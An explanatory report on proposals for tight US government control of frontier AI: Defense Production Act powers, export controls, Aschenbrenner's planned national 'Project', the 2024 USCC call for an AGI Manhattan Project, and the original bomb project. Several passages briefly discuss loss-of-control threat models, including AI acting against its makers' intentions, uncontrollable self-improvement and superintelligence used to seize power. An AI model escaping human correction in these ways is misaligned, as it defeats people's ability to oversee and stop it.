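# Aggressive government control of advanced AI development: costs, risks and destabilising effects

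## What tight government control of AI development would involve

Under aggressive government control of advanced AI development, a state, in most proposals the United States, would decide who may build the most capable AI systems, where, with what equipment and for whom. Proposed measures include a single central project under federal direction, guarded sites, vetted staff, priority access to computer chips and a rapid expansion of electricity supply. American proposals have multiplied since 2024, and in 2026 the federal government used some of the relevant legal powers against one company, Anthropic.

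### What there is to control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. Researchers devise algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns. A company then runs those algorithms on huge quantities of data, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until its answers improve. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without having paid for the research or the training. A frontier training run needs many thousands of advanced chips (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*). These chips sit in data centres, the largest of which draw hundreds of megawatts.

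A government can control some inputs to AI development far more easily than others. Chips are scarce and come from a short supply chain, and data centres and power stations stay in one place. Researchers, however, can resign or emigrate, algorithmic ideas can spread through conversation, and a thief can carry model weights away on a few storage drives. A government can therefore control hardware with ordinary economic powers, but it needs secrecy to control people, ideas and weights.

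In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear weapons and space exploration, where the state was involved from early on. The companies' stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and Hastings-Woodhouse's sets a higher bar by covering all cognitive areas. Superintelligence is AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Barnett and Scher tie the term to "strategically relevant activities", which worry defence planners because a state with such a system might gain a decisive military advantage, a lead large enough to defeat any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. Much of the argument for control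 rests on this possibility, though nobody has shown that AI would provide such an advantage.

### Degrees of control

The lightest form of control is a voluntary agreement, which a company can break without violating any law. The leading American labs signed one at the White House on 29 September 2026, promising to police themselves, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios report.

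Reporting and testing duties are legally binding but leave the decisions to the company. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required any company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to notify the government, outline its safeguards and disclose the results of red-team exercises, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the order did not require any particular test, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would write similar duties into law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists them: published information about each model, written plans for severe risks, incident reports and review by independent verification organisations.

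Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission before it acts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to asking for this on 30 November 2026, when he suggested giving the government authority to block training runs or releases. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan regulatory capture. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models can't.

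Under a compulsory order, the government tells a company to do something or to stop, without waiting for an application. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Other orders could make a company serve the government before its other customers, or sell on terms it has refused.

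The next form of control is a single directed project, or national project, in which the government directs a country's frontier AI development under one authority. Barnett and Scher describe an American version in which the government races to build advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt instead, so they write as critics of the project.

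Public ownership is the tightest form of control. The journalist Ackerman argues for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), saying that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in the major companies.

People often confuse nationalisation with centralisation. Nationalisation means that government takes ownership of AI companies, as distinct from directing or licensing them. Centralisation means reducing several frontier developers to one project, whoever owns it. Sanders's plan would partly nationalise the industry but leave several companies competing. A private merger of the leading labs would centralise the industry without any public ownership. A national project centralises development, but it can run on contracts with companies that remain privately owned.

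Compulsory orders, a single directed project and public ownership are all aggressive forms of control, because the government overrides a company's choice about what to build, whom to serve or whether to remain an independent developer. An emergency shutdown order is the mildest of these, since it can lapse with the emergency. Whether licensing is aggressive depends on how officials grant licences. It resembles the regulation of aircraft makers and drug companies if any developer can get a licence by meeting published safety conditions, but it creates a single project if officials license one developer and refuse the rest.

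### The Defense Production Act

A president who wanted tight control now would probably start with the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that lets the president put government orders first and direct the supply of materials and services for national defence. Four of the Act's seven original titles lapsed in 1953, including the authority to requisition property (Levin 2025, Congressional Research Service testimony). The surviving Act therefore gives no general power to seize an AI company or its data centres.

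The surviving parts of the Defense Production Act cover much of the range from light to tight government control. Title VII includes an information-gathering power, which Biden used for his reporting order, and a procedure for voluntary agreements with industry, which Trump invoked for munitions in 2026, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* describes. Title III lets the government pay to expand productive capacity. Title I contains the compulsory powers. Readers can therefore learn very little from news that a president has "invoked the Defense Production Act" unless they know which title the president used.

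Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require suppliers to prioritise certain orders. An agency attaches a rating to its order, and the supplier must fill it before any unrated orders, even earlier ones, and pass the rating down to its own suppliers. *Defense Production Act*, a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, describes six systems that different agencies run for different kinds of goods; the Commerce Department's covers industrial resources. Orders with the highest rating, DX, need the Secretary of Defense's approval and take precedence over all lower-rated orders. If a government data centre held a DX rating, a chipmaker would have to supply it before the cloud companies already in the queue. A congressional commission recommended this rating for AI in 2024.

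The president can also compel a company to accept a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, according to the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Otherwise it has barely used this power since the 1950s, and courts have hardly tested it. For AI, allocation may be the strongest tool in the Act. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could claim so much of the available computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalisation in practice, although shareholders would still own the companies. She adds that it is contested whether the Act could feasibly be used this way, especially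 without the approval of Congress or the courts.

Rozenshtein considers it well established in law that the government can get priority access to a product a company already sells. Some federal agencies hold that they can also force a company to accept orders for goods it does not ordinarily make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to grant that power clearly and did not. The Commerce Department's regulation lets a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. Courts have also grown sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers on the basis of vague statutory language.

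Much then depends on what counts as a new product. Suppose a developer sells its model on condition that nobody uses it for autonomous weapons, and the government demands the same model without the condition. Officials can say that the weights are identical and only the terms differ, while the developer can reply that it offers no such service to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the broad allocation power arguably favours the government in this dispute. An order to retrain the model to remove restraints added in training looks much more like a demand for a new product. It also raises a free-speech question, because the courts have not settled whether a company's choices in training a model are a form of expression. The government could still point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of critical technology.

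The Act provides a clearer legal basis for ordering turbines or transformers than for ordering a model. Its definition of national defence explicitly includes "military and energy production or construction", as quoted in the Virginia Department of Emergency Management's *Overview and Application of the Defense Production Act*. These powers depend on Congress renewing the Act, which a stopgap measure extends until 11 December 2026 at the latest, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Division A*.

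### Export controls, supplier bans and secrecy

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends listed goods or technology abroad. They mainly restrict foreign rivals, but they also affect American labs, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. Chips are the main target. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but that none had shipped by then. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December the last negotiators had cleared three bills to tighten the rules for inclusion in the annual defence bill. The three bills were not yet law.

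Export controls are easy to apply when a chip is shipped across a border. They are harder to apply to rented chips, because a Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia without importing anything. A US Commerce Department rule of November 2026 addresses this by regulating the hardware. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the rule requires licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China, and sometimes for new uses of chips already on site. A separate bill passed by the House would let the department license the remote access itself.

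Model weights are even harder to control. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. US export law generally exempts published information, so a developer that releases its weights openly puts them beyond export controls. American appeals judges have treated encryption source code as protected speech, but it is unclear whether the same protection covers model weights, which are numbers that no human can read.

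Designating a company a supply-chain risk is a procurement power that lets the government exclude it from covered contracts. *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes one of the underlying statutes, which concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or insert an unwanted function. That wording suits a foreign manufacturer that might hide a back door in a router. When the Pentagon applied the label to an American developer after a dispute over contract terms, an analysis in Lawfare argued that the designation went beyond what the statute authorises. Designation is also poorly suited to building a national project, because it pushes a developer away from the government.

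The executive branch uses security clearances to control who can see classified information, and investigates people before deciding whether to trust them. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and judges seldom second-guess a refusal. Applying this system to AI is difficult because the current executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, which excludes a lab's privately funded research. Officials could bring that research under the order by contract, or by moving the work into a government project, but many of the lab's foreign researchers would then face exclusion because clearances normally go to citizens.

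Since 1946 the US Atomic Energy Act has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone from public sources. Lawyers call such knowledge "born secret". The courts have never finally settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, a magazine with an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The Act does not cover AI algorithms, so Congress would have to pass a new law to treat them the same way. That law would face a stronger free-speech objection than the nuclear one did, because it would restrict mathematics that has many civilian uses, in a field where researchers publish worldwide.

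### Reasons for control, and charges against it

Supporters of tight control argue first that it would help prevent theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation report which found that companies may be unable to keep model weights from a determined state without government help. An American lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model, and supporters who expect AGI to decide the balance of power think the state cannot leave that lead to commercial rivalry. They also point to two dangers to the public. People could use AI to make biological weapons, and there could be a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The companies have conceded much of this last point. OpenAI's founders wrote in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares its makers' aims, might be beyond human control if it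 were far beyond human understanding.

Critics argue that tight control would add to the risk, destabilise relations between states and cost too much. Barnett and Scher rate a US national project "high" for loss of control, war and lock-in (a lasting bad order, such as a stable global dictatorship) and "low" for misuse. They rate today's light regulation "high" for loss of control and misuse, and "mid" for war and lock-in. On these ratings, a project would reduce the risk of misuse, for example by terrorists, but would make war and tyranny more likely and loss of control no less likely. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they show the point in dispute, which is whether a government in a hurry would be more careful than companies in a hurry. The Constitution also requires compensation when the government takes private property, and *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures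 Under Scrutiny*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics, puts Anthropic's value alone at $1.6 trillion. Directing companies by contract would avoid that cost, though the government would still have to pay for chips, power stations and guarded sites.

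## Aschenbrenner's plan for a government AGI project

In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that the US government would take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028 (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He calls the resulting effort "The Project". By his account, OpenAI dismissed him for seeking outside feedback on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. He therefore has a financial interest in the growth he predicts, which is a good reason to check his many figures.

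### From computing power to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner starts with the growth of computing power in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, where he measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power developers used to train their best models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result at about the same rate. He combines the two into "effective compute", which therefore grows about tenfold a year. He then adds gains from what he calls "unhobbling", which means making a model more useful without making it bigger, by letting it reason step by step, use tools or work on long tasks.

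Effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 in 2019, which Aschenbrenner compares to a preschooler, and GPT-4 in 2023, which he compares to a smart high-schooler. He expected it to grow by another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of five, a factor of 100,000. The trends in computing power and algorithms alone give only four orders of magnitude in four years. If algorithms contribute two, as he guesses, reaching five requires a thousandfold increase in computing power and a training cluster that costs $100 billion or more. He calls a cluster of that size plausible and one costing tens of billions very likely.

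He therefore considers AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He defines AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, though he expects the same systems to do nearly all other desk jobs. He concedes that his error bars are large. The labs were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out".

Aschenbrenner considers AI research the most important work to automate because doing so would speed up everything else. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he calculates that a lab could run 100 million automated researchers at once. He assumes tens of millions of AI chips, each renting for about a dollar an hour, and a price of three cents per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. At those prices, the chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute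 produces 6,000 an hour, so the chips could match roughly 200 million people, or 100 million after he reserves half the chips for experiments. The calculation depends on far better models costing no more per token than GPT-4 did.

He claims a much smaller increase in the speed of research, only tenfold, because researchers have to run experiments on chips and the automated researchers would have no more chips than their human predecessors. He thinks they could still make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year by avoiding bugs and choosing experiments better. He says perhaps the most compelling objection comes from his friend James Bradbury, who points out that tens of thousands of academics already study machine learning. If extra researchers helped that much, these academics should be contributing more to progress at the leading labs.

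Davidson and Houlden later modelled this step in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They estimated a probability of about 60% that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into a much shorter period. That supports the kind of acceleration Aschenbrenner describes, but their three-year threshold is much lower than Aschenbrenner's ten years.

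Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030 and expects it to bring a decisive military advantage. Superhuman hacking might disable an enemy's forces, and new weapons would follow. He cites the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, in which Cortés had about 500 Spaniards. Such cases show that a technological edge can decide a war, but not that a few months' lead in AI would provide that edge. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he adds that China is still a serious competitor, so the advantage could go to either side.

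His last premise is that companies can't keep secrets. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he argues that new algorithms will soon matter more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger, and that a spy could pick them up at San Francisco parties. He forecast that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He thinks that if China made stealing model weights its top intelligence priority, a private company probably couldn't prevent the theft without help from American intelligence agencies. He writes that, in some sense, the need for security is enough by itself to require a government project.

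### What the project would look like

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner describes a plan in which a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location sometime between late 2026 and 2028, and the country would build a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time. The researchers would accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs. He says little about how such a site would run. The consultancy Gladstone AI later worked this out in more detail.

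He thinks the government could do this without literally nationalising the labs, although he doesn't rule that out. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs, the big cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, and the labs would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, because Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project. Companies could develop civilian uses once the initial danger had passed, just as Boeing built bombers for the military before it built the 707 airliner.

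The cluster would need about 100 gigawatts of electricity, which Aschenbrenner would generate from natural gas. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he estimates that a cubic foot of gas yields 0.13 kilowatt-hours and that American shale wells produced about 70 billion cubic feet a day in 2020. On those figures, one cluster would burn about a quarter of that output. The power stations would cost around $100 billion, a tenth of the cluster's price. He also wants exemptions from environmental review, easier permits for transmission lines, and federal action to override utility regulation and open up land.

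Aschenbrenner insists that the data centres be built in the United States or close democratic allies, but he does not insist on this for the chip factories. He compares making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting an AGI data centre abroad to building and storing nuclear bombs there. He would rather leave new chip factories to countries such as Japan and South Korea, which seem to build them better than the United States does.

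Aschenbrenner also wants allies to join the project. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear efforts and promised not to use the bomb on anyone without each other's consent. Britain would contribute DeepMind, while Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain and other democracies their industry. Non-members, including some non-democracies, would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the alliance wouldn't use it offensively against them. He expects the United States to enforce this bargain if necessary, so a state that refused it would face pressure from a country seeking overwhelming military superiority.

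### Why he prefers the state to a start-up

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive, meaning that the project will happen whether or not people like it. But he also recommends the project, calling it the only sane option available, and says that if the government is going to step in anyway, it should do so early. A reader could accept his prediction about how officials will behave but reject his recommendation, which depends on whether they would do better than the companies. For example, the reader might expect the government to take over and then manage the work badly.

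Aschenbrenner prefers the state mainly because someone has to command the most powerful weapon in the world, and he doesn't want it to be a chief executive. He thinks it quite plausible that the head of a private lab with superintelligence could overthrow the government. Constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the state's use of force for centuries. He notes that the special governance arrangements at AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He is presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days.

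He also worries that competing companies would rush. A single project with a clear lead could use part of that lead to solve safety problems, whereas rival labs would have to agree to slow down together. He thinks regulation might work if development were slower, but not in a year when the situation changed every week. He admits he isn't confident that a government project would handle these decisions competently.

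Both arguments have gaps. Courts and legislatures can restrain the armed forces only if they know what the armed forces are doing, and secrecy on the scale Aschenbrenner wants would make that harder. Senate confirmation of a few officials would solve only part of this problem. A lead improves safety only if the people in charge are willing to use it to slow down. In his own example, they are considering a three-month delay because their safety tests look ambiguous, when they hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A government would feel that pressure at least as strongly as a company would. Some critics conclude from premises like his that nobody should race at all.

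### Is a national project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner bases his prediction on two precedents. In early 2020 American officials played down Covid, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. After Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic weapons in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale bomb effort didn't begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner expects the government to delay and then rush in the same way with AI, perhaps after a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. The government eventually mobilised in both cases, so they can't show how often governments fail to mobilise.

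Some early critics accepted his technical premises but denied that AI's military importance implies government control. They pointed out that every modern army depends on electricity, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. Armies also need steel, explosives and computing, which governments mostly buy from private industry. They argued that governments can guard the last few steps of production and leave the rest open, because a country with plenty of electricity still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. On this view, Aschenbrenner has generalised from nuclear weapons, which are a rare exception.

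These critics found support in Aschenbrenner's own account of unhobbling. He reports that GPT-4 alone could solve only about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of real software engineering tasks, but 14% to 23% with the tools and procedures of Devin, an AI programming product. If a model needs that much help from added tools and procedures, the Pentagon could buy the same model as everyone else and keep only those additions secret.

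The problem with this reply is that a few engineers can build the extra machinery cheaply and within months. Only a handful of organisations can afford to train the model, so the model is what a rival would most want to steal. The AGI that Aschenbrenner predicts would also need much less of this machinery, because he imagines something like a remote employee who learns the job after being hired. The comparison with electricity therefore suits the models of 2024 better than it suits AGI. Still, it shows that military usefulness alone won't produce a national project. Officials would also have to believe that a stolen model could do enormous damage more or less by itself.

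They would also have to believe it in time. If several companies and countries already had the necessary chips and methods by the time Washington was convinced, the government could take over the leading labs and still not control the technology. Aschenbrenner treats the timing as an open question and expects chaos if the government steps in only at the very end.

Kannegieter (2024) argues in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's premise that AGI will arrive by 2027 depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny. A later arrival would weaken the case for haste and give ordinary regulation the time that Aschenbrenner thinks it lacks, but it wouldn't remove the military argument for a government project.

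*Against Aschenbrenner* rejects his claim that he is only describing what will happen. The essay draws on Nathan Sears's work on existential threats in the twentieth century, which governments tended to treat as matters of national defence rather than as dangers to humanity as a whole. It argues that describing AI in the same way helps to create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner predicts. This argument is persuasive because his audience included the officials whose behaviour he was forecasting. If they started a project because essays like his had convinced them that one was coming, that wouldn't show that it had been inevitable.

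### His forecasts by December 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about the technology have held up better than his political ones. In 2024 the best model he cited scored about 60% on GPQA, a test of very hard science questions on which PhDs in the relevant field score about 80%. He expected models to master the test within a generation or two. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard on a personal blog, GPT-5 had scored 88.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94.3% by May 2026. This fits his forecast that AI would beat PhDs at "raw problem-solving" by 2025 or 2026, at least on exam questions. In December 2026, his forecast of AGI by 2027 still had a year left.

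He was also right that electricity would become a serious constraint. According to the same scorecard, the wait for large gas turbines had reached six years. But that wait makes his trillion-dollar cluster less likely, since a turbine ordered in mid-2026 would arrive in 2032, two years after his date for superintelligence. The government could use the Defense Production Act to move its own order to the front of the queue, but that alone wouldn't produce more turbines.

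Other estimates of the largest future clusters are well below Aschenbrenner's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, cost $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. If the growth trend continues, the leading machine of June 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, which is a fifth of the cost and less than a tenth of the power in Aschenbrenner's estimate. A government might beat the trend by spending more, but Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a centralised national training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand, and suggests that the power supply would be harder to speed up than other parts of the build.

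His prediction that China would obtain key breakthroughs through espionage within two years is difficult to check. That period ended in June 2026, but successful espionage rarely becomes public.

No government AGI project was publicly known by December 2026. The leading American labs were still separate companies, and the accord they signed at the White House in September left them to police themselves. In late November, Amodei was still only suggesting that the government should be able to block training runs. Washington had used strong powers against Anthropic that year, but in a dispute over contract terms, which is nearly the opposite of the partnership Aschenbrenner imagined. His forecast could still come true, because it runs to the end of 2028. He expected officials to start asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027, but a congressional commission had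 already recommended one in November 2024.

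## The call for a new Manhattan Project, and what the first one cost

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended a national AGI project. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study what trade with China means for American security, and it can only advise Congress. All 12 commissioners voted for USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which lists the AGI project first among its 32 recommendations.

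### What the Commission asked for

The commissioners want Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under their proposal, Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, so that suppliers had to fill the project's orders first.

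The recommendation leaves most of the project undecided. It specifies no budget, site or lead agency, and a Reuters report carried by ThePrint noted that it lacked a specific investment strategy. Aschenbrenner expected the labs to merge, but the commissioners don't say whether they would. The government could sign multiyear contracts with several companies and leave them competing, so the plan would not necessarily centralise AI development. The commissioners also don't explain how anyone would keep control of the finished system.

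Even the goal is unclear. The commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, and add that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equalled human experts would meet the first part of the definition and fail the second. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out this contradiction in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the day the report came out. The contradiction matters because an official managing a multiyear contract has to know when the contractor has delivered.

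### Evidence for a Chinese race

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." He was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military.

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the report, set out the Commission's evidence. In 2017, two months after a Google program beat China's best player at the board game Go, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. State-led investment in chips had exceeded $150 billion since 2014, and a new fund had raised another $47.5 billion. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models by June 2024. The government aimed to raise the country's total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025.

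The same chapter contains much evidence that China was behind. The United States led in most inputs to AI, and one estimate put Chinese manufacturers about five years behind in mass-producing the best processor chips. Alibaba's chairman said Chinese firms were at least two years behind their American rivals in AI. Baidu's chief executive complained that China had too many language models, which wasted scarce computing power. Censorship rules required developers to test their models on tens of thousands of questions before release.

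None of this shows that China was racing to build AGI. Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in the passages recommending an American project. He also found that the 2017 plan's target for the size of China's AI industry in 2030 was only a little above ordinary market forecasts. A government expecting AGI would presumably have expected far more growth. He compares Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

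The public evidence can't settle the matter, because the Commission puts some of what it learns from intelligence briefings in a classified annex. But anyone asking Congress to fund a race should be able to show the public more than an industrial policy. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a later research paper by the Commission's own staff, describes a different kind of competition, in which China could gain an advantage by using openly released models throughout its factories and collecting the data they generate. An American lead in the largest training runs might do little to prevent that.

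### Objections to the plan

The physicist Max Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development. Tegmark (2024) called the proposal a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, published the day after the report appeared. He argues that a system better than people at every cognitive task would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself quickly. Nobody knows how to control such a system, he says, and a race would leave no time to find out. He wants the United States to build "Tool AI" for science, industry and defence instead.

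Tegmark overstates some of this. The Commission's definition implies that AGI could do AI research, but not that it would improve at a "terrifying rate", since its experiments would still need chips and time. He also claims a scientific consensus on a question that divides researchers. Still, his objection exposes the largest gap in the recommendation, which is that the commissioners wrote about acquiring AGI as if it were equipment that would do what its owner wanted.

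Other critics accept the need for a huge public programme but want a different model. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, recommend an open, civilian effort like the Apollo programme. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that the country that uses AI most widely will benefit most from it, that wide use requires public trust, and that a secret military project would destroy that trust. They also say a race to build power stations and data centres would favour China, which plans 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. Their programme would pay for education, safety research and energy, and explore technical approaches that companies neglect.

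They largely overlook a drawback of openness. If a project publishes its methods, rivals can use them, so the government would still need to keep secret whatever gave it a lead. Apollo was itself a race against the Soviet Union, and calling a new project peaceful might not reassure Beijing about a system with obvious military uses.

### What Washington did with the recommendation

Congress had not created the programme by December 2026. The closest it came was the defence authorisation act of December 2025, which required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

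The executive branch adopted the Manhattan Project name more readily than the plan. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, according to an essay in War on the Rocks. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. He told the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data on a single platform for researchers to train specialised models and use AI agents to plan and run experiments. The following month the department signed collaboration agreements with two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

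The Genesis Mission has an institutional link to the Manhattan Project, because the Energy Department runs Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, two of the original project's main sites. But the mission aims to speed up research in fields such as energy, materials and biology, and the order sets no goal of building AGI. The partner companies still own their models, compete with one another and decide what to train next. The order provided no new money, since Congress controls appropriations. The mission therefore resembles a national science programme much more than the race the Commission wanted.

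In *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, a Financial Times column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, the historian Adam Tooze finds the White House's comparison unhelpful. The Manhattan Project was the model of technocratic state policy and opened an era of government-funded science at large universities. Tooze notes that the Trump administration strongly opposes that system. Companies and Wall Street pay for frontier AI, and businessmen with enormous conflicts of interest are in charge.

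### The first Manhattan Project

The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb effort in 1942 and had spent about $2 billion on it by the end of 1945, roughly $35 billion in today's money. More than four-fifths of this went to the industrial sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium, and Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where physicists designed the bomb, received about 4%. Frontier AI is similar in that a small number of researchers depend on very expensive equipment.

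About 130,000 people worked on the project at its peak in 1944, most of them in construction and plant operation. Turnover was high, so the total over the war was probably more than half a million. Private companies did much of the work under contract. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. The government did not own these companies, but its AAA priority rating put its orders ahead of others, and it forced landowners to leave the sites it wanted.

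General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided knowledge between sites and told workers only what their jobs required. At Oak Ridge, young women adjusted the dials of uranium-separating machines without knowing what the machines made. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, resisted this rule there because physicists needed to discuss one another's problems. His scientists met every week to talk about the whole design. This probably sped up the work, but it also meant that a spy at Los Alamos could learn far more than one at a factory.

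Several Soviet spies got past the guards, mail censorship and background checks. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with the British delegation, and the Americans relied on British vetting that had missed his communist loyalties. He gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also passed on secrets from Los Alamos. George Koval, a trained Soviet agent, served in the US Army at Oak Ridge.

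The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just over four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. The Soviet device closely copied the American plutonium bomb. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, and many think a shortage of uranium delayed it more than a lack of knowledge did. Fuchs gave the Soviets a design, but they still had to build a reactor and produce plutonium. A government that obtained an AI model's stolen weights would have the finished model, although it would still need chips to run it.

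The monopoly also did not settle what the United States should do next. Its proposal to put atomic energy under international control failed in 1946, and it never seriously tried to stop the Soviet programme by force. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Obsolete reprints, asks supporters of an AGI race what they would do with a lead of a year or two over China. They could sabotage Chinese projects, share the technology or enjoy faster economic growth until China caught up. Aschenbrenner would answer that he expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage.

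The project also outlived its original purpose. American leaders began it because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission had found that the German effort was small and far behind. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos for that reason, but almost everyone else carried on. If officials started an AGI project because they believed they were racing China, and later learned they were not, this precedent suggests they would probably not stop.

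The United States spent far more on nuclear weapons after the war than the $2 billion it spent during it. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate of $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, for the years 1940 to 1996. The Manhattan Project accounts for less than 0.5% of that total, so its budget is a poor guide to what an arms race would cost if an AGI project set one off.

### Could the government outspend the companies?

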